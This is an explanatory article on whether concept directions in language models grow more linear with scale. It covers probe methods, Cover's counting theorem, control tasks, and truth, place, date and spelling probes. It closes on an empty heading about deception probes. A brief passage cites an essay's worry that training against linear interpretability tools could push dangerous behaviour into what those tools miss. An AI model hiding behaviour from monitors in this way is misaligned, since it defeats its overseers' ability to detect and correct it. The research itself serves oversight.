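# How linearity of representations changes with model scale and training

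## What "more linear" means and how it is measured

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers that it revises layer by layer until it can predict the next token. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors, such as one direction for whether a review is positive or negative and another for whether a noun is singular or plural. Many methods for inspecting and controlling language models depend on this hypothesis, because a direction is easy to find and manipulate. Most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than today's most capable ones, so it matters whether the hypothesis holds better or worse as models grow and train for longer.

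An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes for one token at one layer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer reads from a running vector called the residual stream and adds its output back to that vector. The number of entries in the residual stream is the model's width, and each activation is a point in a space with that many dimensions. A concept direction is a vector in this space along which the concept varies.

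*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the usual illustration of linearity to word vectors from 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman". Adding a single gender vector, woman − man, to "king" should then give a vector close to "queen". However, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar and colleagues, 2024) mentions a later finding that the nearest vector to king − man + woman is "king" itself, with "queen" second. Results also vary with the test. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies on one benchmark and under 30% on a larger one.

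### The question about scale

The strong form of the hypothesis says that every feature a network uses is a direction, and researchers have already refuted it. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. The weak form, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, since its defenders can always exclude a counterexample. Lee and colleagues therefore propose tying each claim to a particular model, location in the model, feature and dataset. A study of scale would then change the model and hold the other three fixed. Location is hard to hold fixed, because a model with 36 layers has no exact counterpart to layer 4 of a model with 6.

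The choice of feature can matter as much as the choice of model. When researchers probed a small transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy. The same kind of classifier reached 99% when the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player to move. A low score at one model size may therefore mean that the researcher picked the wrong description of the concept, and the right description may differ between sizes.

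Anwar and colleagues, reviewing open problems in AI safety, observed that most research on scaling concerned benchmark performance and far less concerned changes in representations. They asked, "Does scaling cause the structure of model representations to become more, or less, linear?" Many interpretability methods assume linearity, explicitly or implicitly, so the answer affects whether they will apply to larger models. For example, it would help predict whether a method that produces a working deception detector on a model with 8 billion parameters will also work on one a hundred times larger. The online essay *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* describes a bad case in which linear tools find only what is linear, and training a model against them might push dangerous behaviour into the part they miss. The linearity hypothesis concerns how a network encodes concepts,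 and the steps between encodings can be nonlinear. Nobody expects the whole network to be linear, since it would then be equivalent to a linear regression.

### Four measures

Studies of this question mostly start from a linear probe. Given an activation h, the probe computes a score w · h + b and predicts that the concept is present when the score is positive. The weights w and the offset b are learned in training. Linear decodability is how well the probe does on examples it was not trained on. Researchers report it as accuracy or as AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a quantity such as latitude, they report R², the share of the variance that the probe predicts. A variant for factual relations, the linear relational embedding, fits an affine map from a subject such as France to an object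 such as Paris.

Linear decodability may rise with model size for several reasons. The larger model may have learned facts that the smaller one didn't, in which case any probe would improve. It may hold the same information in a form that is easier to decode linearly. Or its activations may have more dimensions for a linear probe to use.

The linear-nonlinear gap helps with the first of these. It is the advantage of a nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, over a linear probe on the same held-out data. Suppose a linear probe for whether a statement is true scores 60% on a small model and 90% on a large one, while a nonlinear probe scores 62% and 97%. The large model's activations carry more information about truth, and the linear probe recovers much more of it. But the gap has grown from 2 points to 7 because the linear probe also misses more of what the nonlinear probe finds, so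 the large model's representation is less linear by this measure.

The gap between nonlinear and linear probe accuracy has weaknesses too. It must shrink as both probes approach 100%, regardless of the geometry. It also depends on how well the researcher trained the nonlinear probe. With few examples, a flexible probe overfits, and the gap can vanish or turn negative even though the concept lies on a curve.

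Transfer is how well a probe trained on one dataset performs on another, for instance when it is trained on statements about cities and tested on statements about animals. Good transfer suggests that the direction represents the concept rather than a quirk of the first dataset, though the evidence is weaker if both datasets share the quirk. Poor transfer is also ambiguous, because the direction may be right while the offset b is wrong for the new data. A uniform shift in scores can change accuracy but not AUROC, so two studies of the same probe can reach different conclusions about whether it transfers if they use different metrics.

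These measures all describe what an observer can read from activations, not whether the model itself uses a direction, and Lee and colleagues criticize the literature for often conflating the two. Researchers test use by intervening, typically by adding a steering vector (a multiple of the concept direction) to the activations during a run and recording how the output changes. A larger causal effect means that later layers respond more strongly to movement along that direction, but the concept may not lie only along it. Effects are also not directly comparable between models, because the same vector is a larger relative change to short activation vectors than to long ones.

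### Parameters, tokens and capability

"Scale" can mean at least three things: parameter count, number of training tokens, or measured capability. Here it means parameter count, the most common usage, unless another quantity is named.

The Pythia models, which appear in many of the relevant studies, let researchers separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens for every size. They saved 154 checkpoints (copies from partway through training) of each model. A researcher can therefore compare sizes at a fixed number of tokens, or follow one size through training. Size and amount of training can also interact. Biderman and colleagues found a link between how often relevant terms occur in the training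 text and how accurately the model answers, but only after about 45% of training, and mainly in models of 2.8 billion parameters or more.

Capability is a looser measure of scale. A study can order models by benchmark score, as *Did you lie?* (2026) does for lie detectors on 31 open-weight models, and this may be closer to what a safety team cares about. But a benchmark score depends on parameters, data and post-training together, so a study can't attribute a trend across scores to any one of them.

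Parameter count reflects both width and depth. The Pythia models with 1.0 and 1.4 billion parameters have the same width (2,048) but different depths (16 and 24 layers), while those with 2.8 and 6.9 billion have the same depth but different widths. Comparing models within each pair helps separate the effects of width and depth, which is useful because width causes a particular problem for probes.

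### The dimension confound

A larger model usually has longer activation vectors, and a linear classifier with more dimensions can separate more sets of points, even when the labels are arbitrary. In the 1960s, the information theorist Thomas Cover quantified this effect.

Take p points in N dimensions, in general position (any N or fewer of them are linearly independent). There are 2^p ways to divide them into two classes. Let C(p, N) be the number of divisions that a flat boundary through the origin can separate. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Add one more point to the set. Each separable division of the old points yields at least one separable division of the enlarged set. It yields two if some separating boundary passes exactly through the new point, since a tiny tilt then puts that point on either side. Forcing the boundary through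 a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so the number of divisions of this kind is C(p, N − 1). Hence

C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1).

Repeating this step down to a single point gives C(p, N) as twice the sum of the binomial coefficients "p − 1 choose i" for i from 0 to N − 1. For example, four points in a plane have 16 divisions, of which 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 are separable.

Dividing the formula by 2^p gives the share of labelings that are linearly separable, which equals the chance of getting at most N − 1 heads in p − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The share is one half when there are twice as many points as dimensions, and it changes quickly on either side. Cover (1964) therefore put the capacity of a linear classifier at two random patterns per adjustable weight in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*.

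If 1,000 statements are labelled true or false by coin flips, a linear boundary at Pythia-70M's width of 512 can perfectly fit about 78% of the possible labellings. This is the chance of getting at most 511 heads in 999 tosses. The share falls to 50% at 1,024 statements. At Pythia-6.9B's width of 4,096, a linear boundary can fit every labelling of the 1,000 statements. The table applies the same formula to other widths and dataset sizes, rounded to the nearest percent.

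| Model | Width | 1,000 statements | 2,000 statements | 5,000 statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 100% | 86% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A probe's fit to its own training examples is therefore not a valid way to compare these models. With 5,000 statements, a probe can't fit random labels perfectly at 1.4 billion parameters but can at 6.9 billion, and a careless researcher could mistake this for linearity emerging with scale. Real activations often lie close to a smaller subspace, which weakens the effect, but the bias still favors larger models.

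### Held-out data, control labels and regularisation

Testing on new statements removes the crudest form of the problem. If the labels are assigned by coin flip, a probe will be right about half the time on statements outside its training set, however wide the model is. Cover called a new point ambiguous when some boundaries that fit the training data put it in one class and others put it in the other. By his formula, after 1,000 randomly labelled but separable points in 512 dimensions, a new point has about a 98% probability of being ambiguous. In 4,096 dimensions it is certain to be. A perfect fit to the training data is therefore almost no evidence of accuracy on new cases, and accuracy above chance on new cases has to come from some regularity in the data.

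However, that regularity need not be the concept. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed how a probe can score well on held-out text by memorising. They studied part-of-speech tagging on ELMo, an earlier language model that produces a vector for each word in context. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition wherever it occurred. Held-out sentences mostly contain words seen in training, so a probe that has memorised their tags does well on those sentences too. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

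A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. A nonlinear probe's slight lead can therefore come from its extra capacity for memorising, without any curvature in the representation. On a second task, predicting which word in a sentence governs which, the nonlinear probe led by 3.3 points (92.3% to 89.0%), but it did slightly better on the random labels than on the real ones.

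Ranking representations by probe selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The same reversal could occur when comparing two model sizes.

Random labels expose memorisation, but they don't rule out that a real label correlates with something else that is easy to read, such as sentence length or how common a name is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that activations genuinely encode the property in question. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests for a confound of this kind. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning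 will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the true labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Comparisons across model sizes need equally specific controls, because a larger model may well encode the confounding property better too.

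The last of the usual remedies is regularisation, which limits how freely a probe can fit its data, most often by penalising large weights. Hewitt and Liang found that limiting their nonlinear probe to 10 hidden units raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly blanks out parts of the input during training and was then the most popular method, did not reliably help. Without regularisation, a probe with 4,096 weights trained on 1,000 examples may overfit badly enough to make the larger model look less linear, so width can bias a comparison in either direction.

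### Is an accurate probe evidence of a linear representation?

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that even if a study does all this properly, higher held-out accuracy on the larger model would not show that its representation is more linear. Their experiments use vision models, but the argument is general.

If an input is passed through many random, untrained nonlinear functions, a linear probe on the outputs can approximate any sufficiently smooth property of the input, even on new data. The approximation is an average over the random functions, so its squared error falls in inverse proportion to their number. Cover's result concerns fitting labels that have no pattern, which held-out data exposes. Held-out data can't expose this effect, because the probe has found a real pattern, even though the network did not learn to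 arrange the property along a direction. It is debatable how far this applies to language, since it applies most clearly to properties that are simple functions of the input, and the truth of a sentence about chemistry is presumably not one of them.

Kutluozen and colleagues distinguish two cases in which a probe can read the factors of interest linearly, such as the positions of objects in a picture. In a "linear world model", these factors account for most of the variation in the activations, and they do so linearly. In a "kernel machine", the factors occupy only a small part of a much larger curved structure. The researchers propose three tests to tell the two cases apart.

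Reverse predictivity is the share of variance in the activations that can be predicted linearly from the factors, whereas a forward probe predicts the factors from the activations. If an activation holds 2 factors and 198 unrelated quantities of equal variance, a forward probe can recover the factors perfectly, but the reverse score is 2 in 200, or 1%. The score has a ceiling because r factors can explain at most as much variance as the r largest principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most). Spectral concentration measures the extent to which those leading components are linear functions of the factors. The remaining test is transfer to different conditions.

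In a simulation with two known factors, an untrained random network about 100 units wide already allowed near-perfect forward decoding, as good as a trained one. The reverse scores differed widely. At a width of 1,024, they were about 0.2 for the random network, 0.78 for a trained network, and 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights. Both trained networks had perfect forward scores, so a forward probe could not detect how the details of training affected linearity in the reverse sense.

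The tests on real models used 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two visual styles, underwater and Western, with the same underlying object positions. DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer from Meta that learns without labels, had a forward R² of 0.88 for the positions. Its reverse score was 0.18, compared with 0.02 for an untrained copy, and in the underwater scenes the reverse score reached about a third of the ceiling. Probes transferred only partly between styles. With features averaged over the image, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. Training had added linear structure, but not enough for these factors to dominate the representation.

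Using the same regularisation penalty for every model can also distort comparisons. The untrained copy had a forward R² of 0.33 with a fixed penalty and 0.66 with a penalty tuned to each model. Its activations varied much less than the trained model's, so the fixed penalty constrained its probe too much. Language models of different sizes may also differ in the spread of their activations, and using a single penalty for all of them could produce a spurious trend with size.

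Three sizes of DINOv3 give a small test of scale itself.

| Encoder | Width | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Correlation across styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S/16 | 384 | 0.86 | 0.257 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| DINOv3-B/16 | 768 | 0.91 | 0.188 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| DINOv3-L/16 | 1,024 | 0.91 | 0.169 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

As models get larger, decodability rises, the share of variance that the positions explain falls, and transfer stays flat. A researcher could therefore report that larger models are more linear, less linear or no different, depending on which measure they used.

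The falling share is the most striking of these results and the easiest to over-interpret. A larger encoder may represent many more things about a picture, each along its own straight direction, and the share belonging to any fixed set of 12 positions would still fall. Reverse predictivity cannot distinguish this from growing curvature. It can also be higher for an untrained network than for a trained one. On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes on a plain background, an untrained network scored 0.61 and the pretrained one 0.09, because position and size account for so much of the raw image. The case against treating probe accuracy as proof of linearity is strong, but the proposed replacement measures something narrower than linearity. Kutluozen and colleagues expect their tests to apply unchanged to language models once someone specifies the factors, but nobody has a list of factors for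 ordinary text like the 12 coordinates that describe a cartoon scene.

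## Truth and factual concepts in models of different sizes

The best-known evidence that linearity increases with scale comes from experiments on true and false statements. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and concluded that language models represent truth linearly "at sufficient scale". Meta trained all three sizes on about 2 trillion tokens, so the comparison isolates the effect of model size fairly well. But it doesn't establish whether the larger models represent truth more linearly or the smallest one failed to distinguish true statements from false ones.

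### True and false statements in LLaMA-2

Eight of the datasets contain simple statements built from templates, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam." One pair covers the locations of cities and the negations of those statements, and a second does the same for the meanings of Spanish words. A third pair compares numbers between 51 and 99, and the fourth joins city statements with "and" or "or". Three further datasets, taken from earlier work, contain messier claims, some ambiguous. Marks and Tegmark kept the main statements easy so that differences in ability would interfere as little as possible. They also drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements. Otherwise a probe could score well by learning that statements ending in "China" are usually true.

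Truth also correlates with the probability of the text. For the city statements, the correlation between truth and the 70B model's log probability is 0.85. For their negations it is −0.63, because the model still gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on 10,000 snippets of nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. These probes did worse than chance on some of the datasets where probability and truth diverge, so a direction for plausible text can't explain the main results.

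To decide where to read the activations, they ran each model on a false statement, such as one placing Chicago in Canada, and replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from a true version about Toronto. They measured how far each swap moved the model from answering FALSE towards answering TRUE. Some of the influential activations were at the last word of the statement and the full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole claim. The probes read from the full stop.

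Their preferred probe needs no optimisation. Let μ⁺ be the mean activation over true statements and μ⁻ the mean over false ones. The difference-in-means direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

and the probe's estimate that a statement with centred activation x is true is σ(θ · x), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When the test statements come from the training dataset, the probe uses θᵀΣ⁻¹x instead, where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. This corrects for other features whose directions overlap with truth. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, builds a similar correction into the direction itself. If the direction for some irrelevant feature is not at right angles to truth, logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to cancel the interference. The result can be a good classifier that points the wrong way.

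Probes transferred better on the larger models. At 13B and 70B, every type of probe trained on the two number datasets scored above 95% on the Spanish statements, which share neither topic nor wording with the training data. Transfer was weaker at 7B. The difference-in-means probe did worse than the other types at that size, but about as well at the larger ones.

### "Larger than" and "smaller than"

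The change with size is clearest for number comparisons. Marks and Tegmark plotted "larger than" and "smaller than" statements along the two directions in which the activations vary most. At 7B, the statements cluster by surface features, such as whether they contain the token "eighty". At 13B, true statements separate from false ones in both datasets, but the direction from false to true in one is the direction from true to false in the other. At 70B, both datasets separate along the same direction. Marks and Tegmark infer that small models represent surface features, while larger ones linearly represent increasingly abstract concepts, possibly including truth.

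A direction that encodes only whether the first number is greater would explain the pattern at 13B. It would separate true from false statements in both datasets, but with opposite signs, because "x is larger than y" is true when x is the greater number and "x is smaller than y" is true when x is the lesser. For the same reason, a deception probe trained on one kind of statement could label true statements false and false statements true on another.

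The 13B model must already have had a linear direction close to truth, although the plot doesn't show it because the comparison between the numbers accounts for more of the variance. Whether a number statement is true depends on both the comparison and the word "larger" or "smaller", and reverses when only one of them is reversed. A linear probe can't recover truth from separate directions for the comparison and the word, yet linear probes trained on both number datasets at 13B scored above 95% on Spanish vocabulary. Between 13B and 70B, truth became more prominent relative to the comparison.

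A similar change occurs across the layers of a single model. In the early layers of the 13B model, the direction from false to true city statements is opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions are at right angles some layers later and eventually align. A larger model may simply be further along in this process at the layer studied.

The 7B model is the hardest to interpret. Surface features dominate the plot, but a truth direction with little variance wouldn't show up in it. The weaker transfer is equally consistent with a truth direction obscured by other features and with a model that often fails to evaluate the statement. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that a toy transformer memorised facts first and separated true from false later, so a model can also store facts without a general distinction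 between true and false. A nonlinear probe could have shown whether the 7B model encodes truth nonlinearly, but Marks and Tegmark used only linear probes.

### Interventions at 13B and 70B

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the models use these directions. They gave the model a Spanish statement, asked whether it was true, and added or subtracted the probe's direction at the activations they had identified. Let PD⁺ and PD⁻ be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over true and false statements, and let PD⁻\* be the average over false statements after the intervention. The effect of pushing false statements towards true is

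(PD⁻\* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻).

An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. The table gives the effects for logistic regression (LR) and difference-in-means (DM) directions.

| Training data | Probe | False to true, 13B | False to true, 70B | True to false, 13B | True to false, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
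| Cities | LR | .13 | .55 | .19 | .99 |
| Cities | DM | .77 | .58 | .90 | .89 |
| Cities and negations | LR | .33 | .61 | .52 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | DM | .85 | .81 | .97 | .95 |
| Larger than | LR | .28 | .61 | .27 | .96 |
| Larger than | DM | .71 | .67 | .79 | 1.01 |
| Larger than and smaller than | LR | .07 | .54 | .13 | 1.02 |
| Larger than and smaller than | DM | .26 | .66 | .53 | 1.03 |
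| Likely and unlikely text | LR | .05 | .18 | .08 | .46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | DM | .70 | .68 | .54 | .27 |

Every logistic-regression effect rises with model size, most of them steeply. Seven of the ten difference-in-means effects fall, though mostly by a few hundredths. Logistic regression alone would suggest that the 70B model relies on a linear truth direction far more than the 13B model does, whereas difference-in-means with the cities data suggests that it relies on one somewhat less.

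Part of the disagreement comes from the length of the vectors. Marks and Tegmark scaled each one so that adding it moves the average false statement to the probe's score for the average true statement. Under this rule, the difference-in-means vector is exactly μ⁺ − μ⁻. The logistic-regression vector is the projection of μ⁺ − μ⁻ onto the probe's direction, so it is shorter by a factor of the cosine of the angle between the two. A small effect at 13B may therefore partly reflect a wide angle. If the angle narrows at 70B, the two methods should give closer results, and on the cities data they do, with effects of .55 and .58 compared with .13 and .77 at 13B. A narrower angle would mean that truth interferes less with other features in the larger model, but it would not show how linearly the model represents truth.

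The fall in the difference-in-means effects is also hard to interpret. In the 70B model, Marks and Tegmark found information concentrated at the end of the statement for cities but not for the Spanish statements, which are the ones they intervened on, so the intervention may have missed some of the places where the larger model stores the relevant information. The effects are not specific to truth either. At 70B, the difference-in-means direction from likely and unlikely text pushed false statements towards true more strongly than the direction from cities did (.68 against .58). Probability and truth correlate at 0.95 on the Spanish statements, so pushing them towards "plausible" may have much the same effect as pushing them towards "true".

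The intervention results don't include the 7B model, the only size at which the plots show no sign that the model represents truth. The study also covers only three sizes from one model family. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that it can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed", because the statements were chosen to be uncontroversial.

### Negation in other models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested whether truth directions generalize to negated statements in a wider set of models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on negated versions of the same statements. The probes included linear classifiers and a small neural network.

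None of the six topics transferred in LLaMA-2-7B. Four did in LLaMA-2-13B and in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. Bao and colleagues conclude that consistent truth directions emerge only in capable models. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, a lenient criterion that treats a topic at 0.55 the same as one at 0.99.

Parameter count explains these results poorly. Llama-3.1-8B matched the 13B model from the previous generation, and Mistral-7B, from a different company, managed four topics while LLaMA-2-7B, a model of the same size, managed none. Training must account for much of the difference. Bao and colleagues order the models by benchmark performance, which fits the results better but also reflects how much each model knows and how well it handles the word "not".

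The neural-network probe also failed on LLaMA-2-7B. This is only weak evidence that the model lacks a consistent notion of truth rather than representing one nonlinearly, because training only on affirmative statements doesn't push a probe toward a pattern that also covers negated ones. If close association between a city and a country is enough to separate the training data, linear and nonlinear probes can both learn that association, and both will fail on statements containing "not". Training nonlinear probes on both affirmative and negated statements and testing them on new topics would be more informative.

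Bao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's width of 4,096 isn't enough to produce a truth direction without training. When they replaced the model's weights with random ones, the four probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on held-out statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the trained weights.

Probe results also depend on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on city statements is nearly perfect on new ones from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10 it gets negated statements almost entirely backwards, with an AUROC near 0, a problem that goes away in the middle layers. At layer 12, a direction that flips with negation and one that doesn't each explain about a third of the truth-related variance.

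Bao and colleagues also used layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B, so their result of four topics out of six may describe one stage of the model's processing more than the model as a whole. For each model, they chose the layer that best separates true from false statements relative to the spread within each class. This is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen layers correspond to the same stage in every model. A comparison across sizes should show results at every layer.

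The same experiments show a limit to how abstract the truth direction is in models of this size. A probe trained on single facts works on pairs of facts joined by "and" but mostly fails on statements that require counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. Training on a simpler counting task doesn't fix this. A probe trained on lists of two cities scores 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for one trained on lists of five. A linear probe can therefore decode the truth of the longer statements fairly well, but along a different direction. Poulis and colleagues found similar failures as arithmetic expressions grew from one operation to three, and they don't know whether larger models would do better.

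### Places and dates

Truth is a difficult test case because it depends on both the facts a model has learned and how it processes a sentence. Predicting a place's latitude or a song's release date depends mostly on learned facts. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict such values from a model's activations on a name, and compared the two kinds of probe at three model sizes. This comparison is the most direct evidence on whether factual concepts are represented linearly.

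The six datasets each contain between about 20,000 and 40,000 names, so even the widest model has far fewer dimensions than there are examples. The linear probe is a regression with a penalty on large weights, tuned separately for each fit. The nonlinear probe is a neural network with 256 hidden units. The table gives R² on held-out names for probes placed 60% of the way through each LLaMA-2 model.

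| Dataset | 7B linear | 7B nonlinear | 13B linear | 13B nonlinear | 70B linear | 70B nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | .881 | .897 | .896 | .916 | .911 | .926 |
| Places in the US | .799 | .819 | .825 | .824 | .864 | .869 |
| Places in New York City | .219 | .204 | .237 | .230 | .359 | .312 |
| Deaths of historical figures | .785 | .775 | .804 | .818 | .835 | .839 |
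| Songs, films and books | .788 | .746 | .806 | .808 | .885 | .884 |
| News headlines | .564 | .467 | .645 | .656 | .746 | .739 |

Linear decodability rises with size on every dataset, from an average of .67 at 7B to .77 at 70B. The gap between linear and nonlinear probes shows no trend. On average, the nonlinear probe trails by .02 at 7B, leads by less than .01 at 13B, and trails by less than .01 at 70B. For places in the world, it leads at every size, by .016, .020 and .015. So the larger models hold more information about places and dates, but this information is represented about as linearly in the 7B model as in the 70B model.

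The nonlinear probes are imperfect. On headlines at 7B, the nonlinear probe scores .097 below the linear one, probably because it overfitted. A better network might modestly outperform the linear probe at some sizes. But the 70B model would look more linear than the 7B model overall only if better networks raised the 7B scores by more than the 70B scores.

Gurnee and Tegmark also probed six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Decodability again rose with size, and since all Pythia models were trained on the same text, the amount of training can't explain that rise. But the amount of training can confound comparisons between model families. Decodability was far higher in LLaMA-2 models than in Pythia models, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because LLaMA-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

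A linear probe can predict latitude with high R² even if the model has no latitude axis. Suppose the model has only a separate direction for each country. The probe could weight each direction by that country's latitude, and so assign every city the latitude of its country's centre. These latitudes would come from the probe's training data. A larger model with finer features, for regions or cities, would score higher without representing latitude any more linearly.

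To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probes' training data. They measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to the target's true location than the target's own predicted position is, so random guessing gives 0.5. Error rose from .071 with ordinary held-out places to .170 with held-out countries for the 7B model, and from .071 to .164 for the 70B model. The probes could still roughly place an unseen country relative to others, but model size made almost no difference. Date probes transferred better. Leaving out a whole decade of songs, films and books raised the error only from .147 to .158 at 7B and from .105 to .122 at 70B. The larger model had lower date error in both cases.

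Even where a linear probe works well, the underlying shape can be curved. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) re-examines the LLaMA-2-7B activations for release dates and US places. It fits several smooth functions of the date that a linear map can predict from the activations, and together these functions trace a curve. A date can be linearly readable from such a curve, just as height is readable from a point on a spiral staircase. The linear-nonlinear gap would then be close to zero, so it can't show whether the curve gets straighter as models get larger.

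### How much of truth fits on one direction?

A linear probe with thousands of weights can combine many weak signals. A stricter form of linearity would require one dominant direction to carry most of the information. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured this stricter linearity in 14 small models. Vicidomini took 250 pairs of statements that differ in one word, one true and one false, and found the main direction along which the activations within each pair differ, then compared this direction with a full linear probe. Before measuring geometry, Vicidomini checked what share of 200 facts each model could complete correctly. The table shows the three families with more than one size of base model (Granite's are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token).

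| Model | Facts completed | Single direction, AUROC | Full linear probe, AUROC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28% | .705 | .762 | .057 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | .792 | .854 | .062 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38% | .831 | .882 | .051 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | .690 | .831 | .141 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | .785 | .903 | .118 |
| Granite-1B | 26% | .662 | .806 | .144 |
| Granite-3B | 34% | .682 | .832 | .150 |

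Within each family, the larger model completes more facts, and both scores rise. Vicidomini argues that the difference between the two scores shrinks as a model's knowledge grows, so that truth becomes more one-dimensional for facts the model knows. The numbers support this only weakly. As size increases, the difference shrinks between the two Llama models but grows slightly between the two Granite models and between the two smaller Qwen models. The largest change came from instruction tuning rather than size. Tuning cut the difference in Gemma-2-2B from .098 to .007, although the tuned model completed slightly fewer facts than the base model (34% against 36%).

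Any linear readout of truth clearly improves with model size, but larger models also know more of the facts, which could explain the improvement. A given model can't complete most of the facts in the test, so a study could control for knowledge by scoring only the facts that every size gets right. If truth were still easier to decode in larger models on those facts, missing knowledge would no longer explain the improvement.

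### The letters in a word

Spelling comes close to such a test, because even small models encode much of it. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) studied 16 open-weight models from seven families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict properties such as a word's last letter, and always tested them on words the probes hadn't seen. They read activations at the word itself, in a sentence that wasn't about its spelling, and at the end of a prompt such as "The last letter of the word 'cat' is", where the model is about to answer.

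Acharya and colleagues counted only the probe's accuracy above that of the best predictor that sees just the word's length and which letters it contains. This stricter baseline changed several results. When they removed the question, half of the last-letter signal at the end of the prompt remained relative to the common baseline of always guessing the most frequent answer, but none remained relative to the stricter one.

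At the word itself, all 16 models encoded its first, last and most frequent letters above the floor. About 70% of this signal was already in the token embedding, the vector that the first layer receives for each token. The signal did not grow reliably with model size. Its correlation with the logarithm of parameter count was 0.47 for the last letter, just short of significance, and close to zero or slightly negative for the other two.

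Asking the question adds a second signal at the end of the prompt, and this one grows with model size. For each tenfold increase in parameters, the extra accuracy from asking increases by about 13 percentage points for the last letter and 19 for the most frequent letter. All of the growth occurs in the later layers, and in the first quarter of the network the increase is indistinguishable from zero. The last letter is harder to read at the end of the prompt than at the word in Qwen3-0.6B (26 versus 31 points above the floor), but easier in Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters (43 versus 34).

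Whether linear decodability grows with model size therefore depends on which token is probed. Researchers who probed only the end of the prompt might conclude that larger models know more about spelling or represent it more linearly, while those who probed the word itself would find little change. Some of the growth at the end may result from the transformer design. The network's last step is a linear map from the activation to a score for each possible next token, so a model about to give the right answer must represent that answer in a nearly linear form. Larger models answer correctly more often, so decodability near the output would rise with their accuracy regardless of how they store the information earlier on.

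Acharya and colleagues leave open whether the late signal comes from new computation, from combining information spread across a word's tokens, or from converting existing information into a form that a linear probe can read. They did not fit nonlinear probes, and they note that a small neural network might recover more from the word's own tokens than a linear probe does. If it did, and if the late layers of larger models made that information linearly readable, those models would be more linear at the end of the prompt without containing more information about the word.

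## Deception probes in models of different sizes

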